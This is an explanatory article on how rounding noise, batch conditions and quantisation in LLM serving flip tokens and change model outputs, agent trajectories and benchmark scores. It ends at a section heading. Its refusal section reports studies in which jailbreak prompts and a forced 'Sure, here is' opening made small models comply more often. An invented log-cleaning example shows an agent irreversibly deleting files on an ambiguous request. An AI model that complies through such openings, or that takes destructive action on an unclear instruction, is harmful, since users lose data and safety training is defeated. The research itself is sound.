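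In BF16, nearly every MATH500 question got at least two different responses across the 12 set-ups, usually diverging within the first hundred tokens, yet the total number of correct answers hardly changed. Either many of the differing responses must have reached the same result, or gains on some questions must have offset losses on others, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

Answer length matters in practice because users pay for tokens and wait for them. Reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens in this experiment, and the length of their answers to a typical AIME'24 question had a standard deviation of more than 8,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, the standard deviation was 211 tokens. Yuan and colleagues point out that this variation undermines claims to have made reasoning shorter, unless researchers control for it.

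Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the leading token's probability varied across set-ups while the texts were still identical. For the reasoning model in the table, running MATH500 on two L40S GPUs, the standard deviation was 0.33 percentage points in BF16 and 0.045 in FP16. The variation tended to be slightly larger with small batches than with large ones. They suggest that this is because small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors build up.

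The spacing of values in BF16 and FP16 implies a ratio close to eight. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the errors directly in six model families and found a ratio of exactly 8 between BF16 and FP16, and of 8,192 between FP16 and FP32. If flips became rarer in the same proportion, FP32 answers would almost never diverge. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, moving from FP16 to FP32 reduced the share of diverging MATH500 questions only from 86% to 5.8%. (The paper's main text gives 2.2% for FP32, but its appendix gives 5.8%.) Something besides the number of fraction bits probably contributed, perhaps an operation that still ran at lower precision.

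### Does averaging over samples help?

Many researchers avoid greedy decoding and report a model's average accuracy over several sampled answers. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this average also changes with GPU count and batch size, comparing six combinations of the two. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with four answers per question on MATH500 and either 16 or 64 on AIME'24.

The benefit of higher precision is much less clear with random sampling than with greedy decoding. On MATH500, the average accuracy of the reasoning model from the table had a standard deviation of 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24, the standard deviation was 1.72 in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32 with 16 answers per question, but with 64 answers it was lower in BF16 (0.37) than in FP32 (0.74). Yuan and colleagues attribute this reversal to the small number of questions and the randomness of sampling.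 Average accuracy also varied less in FP16 than in FP32 in four of their 12 comparisons.

Numerical noise interacts with sampling. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32 had the same average on AIME'24 in all six set-ups, which implies that the runs used the same random draws. Once a rounding error changes one sampled token, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer is effectively a new sample. Much of the measured spread is then ordinary sampling variation that the shared random draws would otherwise have removed. Averaging over more answers reduces this variation.

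Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over several sampled runs and reporting error bars. Researchers who can afford only one greedy run should use FP32.

### LayerCast and the cost of FP32

Running a whole model in FP32 needs twice as much memory as running it in 16 bits. Yuan and colleagues reduce this with LayerCast, which keeps the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before they are multiplied. All the arithmetic then runs in FP32, but only a small part of the model is in that format at any time. They report that LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

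They tested LayerCast on the same 7-billion-weight reasoning model in six set-ups, using two or four A100 GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME'24 questions. With LayerCast it solved 13 in all six, as it did in full FP32. The BF16 average was slightly higher, at 13.7, so the extra precision made the score repeatable but did not improve it. On MATH500, LayerCast reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 1.14 points to 0.11.

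LayerCast can be very slow because ordinary FP32 arithmetic doesn't use the GPU's fast tensor cores. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) gives timings for Qwen3-14B, in milliseconds per generated token:

| | A100 | H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 108 | 42 | 55 |
| LayerCast in FP32 | 1,332 | 547 | 243 |
| HEAL | 236 | 92 | 117 |

LayerCast took 12 to 13 times as long as BF16 on the two NVIDIA GPUs and more than four times as long on AMD's. HEAL, the paper's own method, works within 16-bit memory and took a little over twice as long as BF16. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that its kernels were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast across all 36 tests. The largest gains came on the L40S, where fetching weights from memory takes most of the time. LayerCast reads the converted 32-bit weights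 during generation, while the newer kernels read the 16-bit originals. Both papers promote a competing method, but both sets of measurements show that LayerCast is much slower than it needs to be.

Greater precision also doesn't guarantee agreement with another machine. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compares logits from an AMD GPU with reference logits in BF16. Using LayerCast's approach on the AMD side reduced the mean squared difference by 42.5% for the Jais model but increased it by 13.5% for OLMoE. FP32 brings a result closer to the exact value, which can move it further from a reference that contains its own BF16 rounding errors.

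### Where the flips arise

If most flips came from one part of the network, a resource-intensive remedy would be unnecessary. Du and colleagues looked for such a part by comparing the same models in different number formats. Most of their detailed experiments used TinyLlama and 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval and MBPP (both programming tasks).

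On GSM8K, TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 outputs matched in full on 41% of prompts. When both runs used FP32, all outputs matched. In a separate test on another GPU, FP16 and FP32 outputs matched on 88% of prompts, which suggests that BF16 causes most of the disagreement.

Two further controls tested other explanations. PyTorch's settings for deterministic computation did not change the 41% figure. Du and colleagues also ran the same BF16 weights with BF16 and with FP32 arithmetic, and 42% of outputs matched. They conclude that rounding, not the choice of GPU kernel, is responsible. But changing the arithmetic also changes the kernel, so this test mainly shows that outputs can diverge even when the stored weights are identical.

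The difference between the BF16 and FP16 calculations grew steadily through TinyLlama's 22 layers on every prompt. Before the final matrix multiplication, it was about as large on prompts whose outputs agreed as on those whose outputs diverged. But the margins were very different. Of the 59 diverging prompts, 30 had an exact tie at the first differing token, while prompts with matching outputs had a median margin of about 5.9 at the positions chosen for comparison. The typical error in a single logit was 0.026.

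This suggests a remedy that takes less compute, which is to repeat only the last multiplication in FP32, and only when the margin is below 0.001. In BF16 this threshold catches little except exact ties, because unequal logits above 8 differ by at least 0.0625. In the earlier example, FP32 would keep 18.06 and 18.05 distinct, so the first token would be chosen in both runs.

The repair applied to about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. The share of matching outputs rose from 41% to 63% on GSM8K, from 36% to 61% on HumanEval and from 30% to 55% on MBPP. The repair can't help when the inputs to the last multiplication already differ too much.

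Using FP32 for more of the calculation reduced the match between BF16 and FP16 outputs, unless it covered the whole calculation. When Du and colleagues repeated the last multiplication in FP32 at every step, 60% of GSM8K outputs matched. When they added the preceding normalisation to the gated repair, only 44% did. They attribute the worse results to changes at steps where the two formats had previously agreed, since each change can alter the rest of the output. Running all the arithmetic in FP32 raised the match to 88%. The other 12% still differed because the stored weights had already been rounded differently in BF16 and FP16.

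The study covers small models, with 1.1 to 7 billion weights in the main comparison. Its remedy works only on lightly loaded servers, and the benefit disappeared with eight requests in a batch. The benefit was also almost zero when every linear layer ran in FP8. It ranged from 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B to zero for some Qwen models, whose calculations differed too much before the last step.

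The effect on correctness varied just as widely. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, making 19 outcome flips (tasks that succeed under one condition and fail under the other). Llama-3.2-3B, prompted in its usual chat format, solved 66% of the problems and had outcome flips on only 2%. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B's two versions of a program differed in at least one token on about 74% of the 164 tasks, but only 4 tasks changed between passing and failing.

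Sindiramutty tried to prevent flips by training models to have wider margins. The training adds a penalty whenever the gap between the two largest logits is smaller than a threshold, set at twice a high value of the measured noise. On GSM8K, this reduced token flips by 35% and the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and it fell more when the margins were wider. Unlike FP32, this method adds no computation when the model runs, but it does change the model.

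### Predicting flips from a change in probabilities

Quantisation usually shifts logits much more than changing the order of addition does. Developers often report this shift as a KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Felicio studied how many tokens change at a given divergence, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations include plain rounding to between 3 and 8 bits, GPTQ, AWQ, KV-cache quantisation, removing weights or whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights.

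Each copy processed exactly the same text as its original, and Felicio compared their predictions at every position. With this technique, known as teacher forcing, an early flip doesn't change the text for later comparisons. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the next token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of positions, the three measures are

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

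$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_v \max\bigl(0,\; p_t(v)-q_t(v)\bigr)$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\right]$$

TV (total variation) is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The formula adds up only the losses, because the other tokens gain the same amount. The flip rate is the share of positions at which the most probable token differs.

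Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%.

| The copy's probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence | Token flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, 47%, 5% | 0.02 | 0.00084 | no |
| 46%, 49%, 5% | 0.04 | 0.00337 | yes |

The second copy has moved twice as much probability as the first, so its total variation is twice as large, but its KL divergence is four times as large. KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, and near a minimum a smooth curve rises with the square of the distance from it.

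Flips increase in proportion to the shift itself. Let $\rho$ be the share of positions per unit of margin close to zero, and $|\Delta|$ the average change in the margin. Then

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho\,|\Delta|}{2}$$

The formula divides by two because about half the changes widen the margin and so can't cause a flip. If 2% of positions have a margin below 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.2, and an average change of 0.05 flips about 0.5% of tokens. Doubling the change doubles the flips and quadruples the KL divergence, so flips grow roughly as the square root of KL. For a given model and text, very different alterations followed nearly the same curve of flips against KL.

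However, the curve differed between models and texts. The number of flips at a given square root of KL varied about fourfold, mostly because KL is averaged over tokens before the root is taken. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in ten has a divergence of 0.1 and the rest have none. Both texts have a KL of 0.01. But the average of the square roots, which the number of flips tracks, is 0.1 for the first text and only 0.032 for the second. GSM8K resembles the second text, since most of its tokens are almost certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

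Total variation needs no square root, so it avoids this problem. The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 over the 802 copies and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means about 3% of token choices have changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to one. If only two tokens are possible, the leader's probability is $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ for a margin $g$, and a small change $\Delta$ moves it by $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,|\Delta|$. If all margins are equally common, the average over positions is

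$$\mathrm{TV} \approx \rho\,|\Delta| \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg = \frac{\rho\,|\Delta|}{2}$$

The integral is one half because the leader's probability rises from 0.5 at a margin of zero towards 1 at large margins. The result matches the formula for flips. In real text, large margins are rarer than this assumes, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also account for some of the variation, which lowers it. Felicio found that these two effects largely cancel, but nothing guarantees that they will, and the mathematical upper limit allows several times more flips.

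Felicio then tested predictions registered in advance. On a new set of Python programs, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, which came from the original 19. On code, it fell below one for two of three models from outside the study, with a median of 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Felicio couldn't test FP8 because 10 of the 12 runs produced infinite or undefined logits. With 2-bit rounding, at least 94% of token choices changed, and the square-root rule for KL no longer held.

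Most of the study concerns altered models, and its formulas need adjusting for numerical noise in BF16. When the disturbances were smallest, exact ties between BF16 logits caused most of the flips, so Felicio recomputed the logits in FP32 for every margin analysis. Those ties still occur on a server that keeps its logits in BF16.

A flip rate also doesn't measure how much harm the flips do. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and almost the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

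### How small rates add up

A low flip rate per token can still make most long answers diverge. If every token has an independent chance $p$ of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, about 10% of 100-token answers contain a flip, as do 63% of 1,000-token answers and 99% of 5,000-token answers.

Quantised models usually diverge much sooner. In Felicio's study, plain rounding to 4 bits gave a median KL divergence of 0.108. Under the study's range of conversion factors, this corresponds to a flip at roughly 4% to 19% of positions. Even at 4%, the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one flip within 50 tokens.

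Treating tokens as independent is a simplification, because the risk depends on the margin and margins vary with the text. In the Thinking Machines experiment, for example, all 1,000 completions were identical until they reached the name of a birthplace. Repeating a prompt leads to the same near-ties each time, while most of the tokens around them are never at risk.

The risk also varies between answers. Suppose half of all 1,000-token answers have a flip rate of 0.2% and the other half have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.1%, but only 43% of answers diverge instead of 63%. Felicio found that disagreements cluster in tests where one model drafted tokens for another. When its only input is an average flip rate, the formula therefore probably overestimates how many answers diverge.

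Yuan and colleagues' FP32 results are consistent with longer outputs diverging more often. On their hardest set of programming problems, the two reasoning models diverged on 24% and 30% of questions, while the two ordinary models, which could write at most 2,048 tokens, diverged on 0% and 7%. They also found that the leading tokens in reasoning models are often nearly tied, so length may not explain the whole gap. An agent's trajectory can be even longer, so at least one token is likely to flip, though a flip from "the" to "that" may not change the result.

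## How can one changed token lead an agent to a different reading of its task?

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the old logs" on a server, which could mean deleting them or moving them to an archive. In this invented example, the agent gets the request 100 times at temperature zero, while the load on the model's server varies. It sets out to archive the logs in 90 runs and to delete them in 10. Four of those 10 runs switch to archiving after a tool result, so 6 runs end in deletion.

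### From a token to an end state

The token that flips can be a word in the agent's plan, not just "delete" or "archive". Suppose the agent starts by writing a plan, and the two leading candidates for one token, "tidy" and "free", are nearly tied. Adding the same numbers in a different order can then determine which one the agent writes.

| | 90 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "tidy" | "free" |
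| Sentence | "I'll tidy up the log folder." | "I'll free up the space that old logs are using." |
| First command | list the folder's contents | measure disk usage |
| Evidence | a subfolder holds compressed logs from earlier years | the disk is 91% full |
| Next step | compress the old logs and move them to the subfolder | delete the old logs |

Each step is reasonable given the one before it. An agent has good reason to delete old files if it sees that the disk is nearly full, or to add to a subfolder of earlier archives if it sees that one exists. The disk was nearly full and the subfolder existed in all 100 runs, but the first command determined which of these facts entered the prompt.

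Rounding matters only at the start of this chain. After that, the different prompts would usually lead to different continuations even with exact arithmetic.

### Wording, method and interpretation

Most token flips don't change the agent's task interpretation, which is what it takes the instruction to ask for. If one run begins "I'll check the log folder" and another "Let me look at the log folder", and both then issue the same command, only the wording has changed. If one run compresses each file separately and another packs them all into a single file, the method has changed, but both runs are archiving. In this example, the task interpretation changes only when a run sets out to delete the files instead.

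One way to tell a new method from a new interpretation is to compare the results that would complete the task. Both ways of compressing the old log files lead to the same kind of result, with the files safely in the archive, but a run that set out to delete them isn't finished while they still exist.

Whether a run succeeds or fails doesn't reliably show whether the agent's reading of the task changed or only its method. Packing all the old files into a single archive might fail because the disk has no room for it, while compressing them one by one succeeds, even though both runs read the instruction the same way. Runs that archive the files and runs that delete them read the instruction differently, but both would pass a test that only checks whether the files have left the log folder.

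Software that compares runs can misclassify new wording as new behaviour. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for prompts on which small chat models switch between refusing and complying when only the batch conditions change. Of 63 manually reviewed candidates, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as rephrased refusals counted as changes.

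A difference in wording can also be mistaken for a difference in substance. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which compares repeated runs of clinical agents, reports that agents can change what they order without changing the benchmark score. But in two groups of five runs where every run passed, the orders differed only in their label, not in their code. The agents that changed the substance of an order never passed all five runs, so the study shows that agents can fail inconsistently, but not that they can pass every run with substantively different orders.

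### Sixty thousand coding runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest set of repeated agent runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in which an agent has to resolve a GitHub issue and automated tests check its work. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent loop) and two temperature settings ten times on each task, which produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

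The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the ten runs, in percentage points. The usual temperature was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model | nano-agent, usual temperature | nano-agent, temperature zero | R2E-Gym, usual temperature | R2E-Gym, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
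| Devstral-2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in scores in any of the six pairings. Qwen3-32B's score in R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. The apparent increases in spread are less certain, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

The total score also hides much of the variation between runs. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks in an average run, but its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts was 24.9 percentage points higher. It therefore solved many tasks in some runs but not in others.

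Bjarnason and colleagues also located the divergence point, the first token at which two trajectories for the same task differ. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding medians were tokens 9 and 32. Even at temperature zero, the runs typically separated within the first 1% of the trajectory.

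In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same task twice at temperature zero. The task was to make Django's Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, work with ordinary Python loops. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

The first tool calls also differed. In the run with "search", the agent guessed the location of the class and searched a single file, while in the run with "check" it searched a whole directory. The narrower search found the right file, but the agent inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the task failed. In the run with the broader search, the agent examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed the tests.

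The two runs had opposite outcomes, but the agent interpreted the task the same way in both. Each time, it correctly identified the method it needed to add to the class. The runs differed in the agent's approach to finding the code.

The comparison also covers only one pair of runs. The failed run had found the right file by the time it misplaced the code, and other runs that began with "search" might have placed it correctly. An experimenter could measure how much token 94 mattered by forcing each of the two continuations in many runs and comparing the success rates.

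### Server noise or a changing environment?

The variation at temperature zero can't all be attributed to numerical noise. Bjarnason and colleagues name both inference engines and environments as sources, and their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. For example, a command might time out on one run and finish on another, which would change the agent's next prompt even if the model's arithmetic were identical. The researchers also ran Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service, where they couldn't control the serving state.

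The first difference in the Django pair arose before the agent had called any tool, when both runs still had the same prompt, so a changing environment can't have caused it. Differences in the server's arithmetic are the likely cause. After the first tool call, though, the environment could also have contributed to the outcome.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to remove the noise on the model's side. Their agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing, and the tasks come from a benchmark called OSWorld. They ran three open models at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference. If every run had then been identical, the share of tasks solved in all three runs would have equalled the average success rate of a single run. Instead it was much lower:

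| Model | Average success in a single run | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 29.0% | 20.5% |

If the batch-invariant mode worked fully for these models, the remaining variation must come from the desktop. For example, a screenshot taken half a second earlier could show a window that hasn't finished loading.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also made cosmetic changes to the desktop that didn't affect the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's share barely changed. An agent can therefore be sensitive to tiny differences in what it reads from a tool as well as in arithmetic. Small coding tasks with fixed files leave less room for such effects than a live desktop does.

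### "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively"

Some tokens are more likely than others to change the direction of an agent's reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (June 2026), Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues compared full-precision reasoning models with their quantised versions on mathematics, programming and science questions. They looked in detail at one model with 1.5 billion weights, comparing the BF16 original with a 3-bit version made with AWQ.

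Lotfi and colleagues ran both versions on the same text, calculated the KL divergence between their predictions, and averaged it for each token that the 3-bit version had chosen at least 50 times. The tokens with the highest averages included "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "maybe" and "verify", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. Mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest averages.

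The versions differed most where the original was already uncertain about the next token. The rank correlation between their KL divergence and the original's uncertainty was 0.92. Uncertainty usually means a small margin between the top candidate tokens, so ordinary numerical noise should also be most likely to change the token at these positions.

On MATH-500, quantisation to 3 bits reduced this model's accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average reasoning from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Lotfi and colleagues attributed 19 of the original model's 72 errors and 139 of the 3-bit version's 265 to overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer but then fails to commit to it.

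They then lowered the logits of 50 hesitation and redirection words at every step. With the best setting, overthinking errors in the 3-bit version fell from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. In tests of several quantised versions of the same model, lowering the logits of 50 random tokens had almost no effect, while raising the logits of the hesitation words made reasoning much longer and less accurate. This is good evidence that such words help cause the long reasoning and some of the errors.

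One example does involve a second reading of the task, which was to write the largest eight-digit base-2 integer in base 10. The original model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit version also reached 255, but continued "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" It then considered whether the integer should have eight digits in base 10, and never finished its answer.

The study doesn't show how often quantisation changes a model's interpretation of a task. "Wait" can introduce a check of the arithmetic or a new method just as easily as a new reading of the question. Lotfi and colleagues also didn't count misreadings separately, since their category of logical errors covers both misunderstood problems and bad plans. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and didn't test agents. The 1.5-billion-weight model at 3 bits is also an extreme case. Its 4-bit AWQ version scored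 83.0% on MATH-500, and a model with 14 billion weights lost only 4.0 points on average at 3 bits.

More hesitation isn't always harmful. In the log-cleaning example, the agent could write "Wait" and then abandon its plan to delete the files.

### What keeps a branch going?

The most general reason is that a model conditions on its own words. After an agent writes "I'll free up the space that old logs are using", deletion becomes a more likely continuation. The agent's commands then return information about space, which further favours this reading of the task.

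Research on conversations suggests that models often fail to correct an early assumption. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation (2025)*, 15 language models did more than a third worse on average when a simulated user revealed a task over several messages than when the whole task came in one message. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a final solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. The paper's conclusion that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover" is too strong as a general rule, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but an agent that keeps to its first plan has the same problem.

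*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares ten runs of each of 100 tasks and concludes that an agent's first search query largely determines the rest of its trajectory. With a Llama model, runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, and accuracy on those tasks was 71.7%, against 85.8% on tasks where they diverged later. With Claude and GPT-5, runs diverged that early on only 4% to 6% of tasks. The accuracy gap doesn't prove that early divergence causes errors, because difficult tasks could lead to both.

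An irreversible action also makes a branch permanent. An agent that finds the subfolder of earlier archives before it deletes anything can still change its plan, but one that finds it afterwards can't restore the files without a backup, even if it recognises the mistake. Archiving is the less risky reading because the agent can still delete the files later.

### What brings a run back?

In the example, four of the ten runs return because they list the old files before deleting them. The list includes the subfolder of archives, so the agent revises its plan. The other six go straight from measuring the disk to deleting the files.

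Suppose a share $b$ of runs starts on the less likely reading, a share $r$ of those returns, and a share $s$ of the remaining runs switches to the less likely reading later. The share that ends on it is

$$b(1-r) + (1-b)s$$

With $b = 0.1$, $r = 0.4$ and $s = 0$, the result is 6%. If 3 of the 90 archiving runs also switched to deletion after finding the disk nearly full, the total would be 9%. A count of first plans would give 10% in both cases, and a count of final results wouldn't show how many runs had switched plans.

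A clarifying question can prevent the problem. If the agent asks "Should I delete the old logs or archive them?" before acting, the user's answer enters the prompt and outweighs the accidental difference between "tidy" and "free". Answering one extra message is a small inconvenience compared with losing the files.

To test ways of resolving ambiguity, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what would count as success or, after a failure, had a simulated user tell the agent what had gone wrong. For comparison, they also let agents retry without feedback. Agents could retry up to five times with or without feedback. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

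| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries without targeted feedback | Retries with targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Targeted feedback worked best for all three models. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions was slightly more reliable than repeated attempts without an explanation of the error.

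These results are probably better than an ordinary user could achieve, because the clarified instructions drew on the benchmark's own evaluation code and the simulated user had access to evaluation signals. A real user may not notice a mistake, or may notice it only after the files are gone. Clearer instructions also made individual runs more successful, with GPT-5's average rising from 57.6% to 68.1%, so the gain in reliability doesn't come only from choosing the same reading every time.

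### Ambiguous requests in repeated runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared ambiguous requests with clearer ones. Six models performed 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

Runs resembled each other less when the task was ambiguous. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of the tool sequences was 0.79 for ambiguous tasks and 0.89 for the others. The average similarity of the arguments that agents passed to the tools was 0.52 for ambiguous tasks and 0.72 for the others. Across all tasks, 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps.

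The fixed tools rule out the environment as a cause, but the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so random sampling could have caused all of these differences. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of numerical noise. Yagubyan also compared tool calls without labelling how the agent interpreted the request in each run. Two agents could be preparing the same briefing even if one starts by reading tomorrow's calendar and the other by searching for related emails.

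### Controlled tests of refusal

Studies of refusal come closer to a controlled test because researchers can label a refusal more easily than an interpretation. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few tokens of its reply, so a prompt near the boundary between refusing and complying resembles an instruction with two plausible readings.

Kadadekar varied the batch conditions while keeping the prompt and weights fixed and the temperature at zero. In the first set of tests, on three models of 1 to 3 billion weights, a single reviewer judged 17 changes to be genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, automatic scoring found changes on 0% to 2.39% of safety prompts, depending on the model, though this scoring can mistake new wording for a new decision.

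Kadadekar then took 55 cases whose scores had changed before and reran them in vLLM, once in its normal mode and once in its batch-invariant mode. The normal mode produced 22 changed labels and 25 changed texts, while the batch-invariant mode produced no changes. Differences in arithmetic between batches therefore caused these changes. Because the cases were chosen for being unstable, 22 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary prompts are affected.

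*The Instability of Safety (2025)* reports a much higher average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero, which rises to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The random seed can't explain the changes at temperature zero, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, varied the precision of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using greedy decoding. When Kaya repeated 100 replies with the same 16-bit weights, two of the models produced identical text every time, so noise between runs can't explain the differences between their versions.

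In one test, models had to continue a reply to a harmful request, starting from the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. Moving from 16 to 8 bits changed the label on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The overall rates of harmful replies didn't change significantly. Kaya suggests that many replies were close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, where a small change to the weights can alter an early token and make the rest of the reply either one.

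Another of Kaya's tests supports the idea that the opening words matter. On 400 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the 16-bit Llama complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. When Kaya made both versions begin with "Sure, here is", the gap shrank to 1.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the forced opening also made both versions comply more often, so the two tests aren't perfectly comparable.

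Two runs can interpret a request in the same way and still differ in whether they refuse it. These experiments also used single replies from small models, without tools that could reinforce or correct an early choice.

No published experiment seems to have varied only serving conditions or precision and labelled how an agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction. The claim that numerical noise or quantisation can change how an agent interprets its task is therefore an inference. It is plausible because changes in batch arithmetic can reverse a refusal and early differences can lead agents to opposite outcomes. The rate of 10 in 100 in the log-cleaning example is invented, and the real rate for such requests could be far lower.

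## Are these differences bias or variance?

In the log-cleaning example, the agent archives the old files in 94 of 100 runs and deletes them in 6. If the user wanted an archive, those 6 failures are almost entirely variance, because they come from runs that differ from the agent's average behaviour. If a quantised version of the same model deleted the files in all 100 runs, its failures would be bias, because its average behaviour would be wrong. Retrying after a failure would probably succeed with the original model, but would fail again with the quantised version.

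### Splitting the error on one task

Let the outcome $y$ of a run be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The target is 1, so the squared error $(1-y)^2$ is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its average outcome is $p$ and its average squared error is $1-p$.

The bias is the gap between the target and the average outcome, so its square is $(1-p)^2$. The variance is the average squared distance between a single outcome and the average outcome. A share $p$ of the runs lies $1-p$ above the average, and a share $1-p$ lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

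$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Together, the two parts make up the whole error:

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

With a success rate of 94%, the error is 0.06, of which 0.0036 is bias squared and 0.0564 is variance.

An agent can have low variance because it fails nearly every time. If quantisation lowers its probability of success, $p$, from 0.9 to 0.5, bias squared rises from 0.01 to 0.25 and variance from 0.09 to 0.25. If $p$ falls further to 0.1, bias squared rises to 0.81 but variance drops back to 0.09.

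Two agents can also have the same average score but very different variance. In this example, each agent attempts two tasks, and the last two columns are sums over both tasks.

| | Success rate on task 1 | Success rate on task 2 | Average score | Bias squared | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |

With two attempts at each task, agent A has a 75% chance of solving it at least once, while agent B gains nothing from a second attempt.

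Real agents fall between these extremes. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks in an average run at temperature zero and about 60% at least once in five attempts. The second figure would have been 35.4% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, and 89% if it had a 35.4% chance on every task.

Total scores hide this kind of variance because lucky results on some tasks cancel unlucky results on others. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 500 independent tasks, its total score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. All the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured were smaller than that.

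### Why a better agent can have higher error-incoherence

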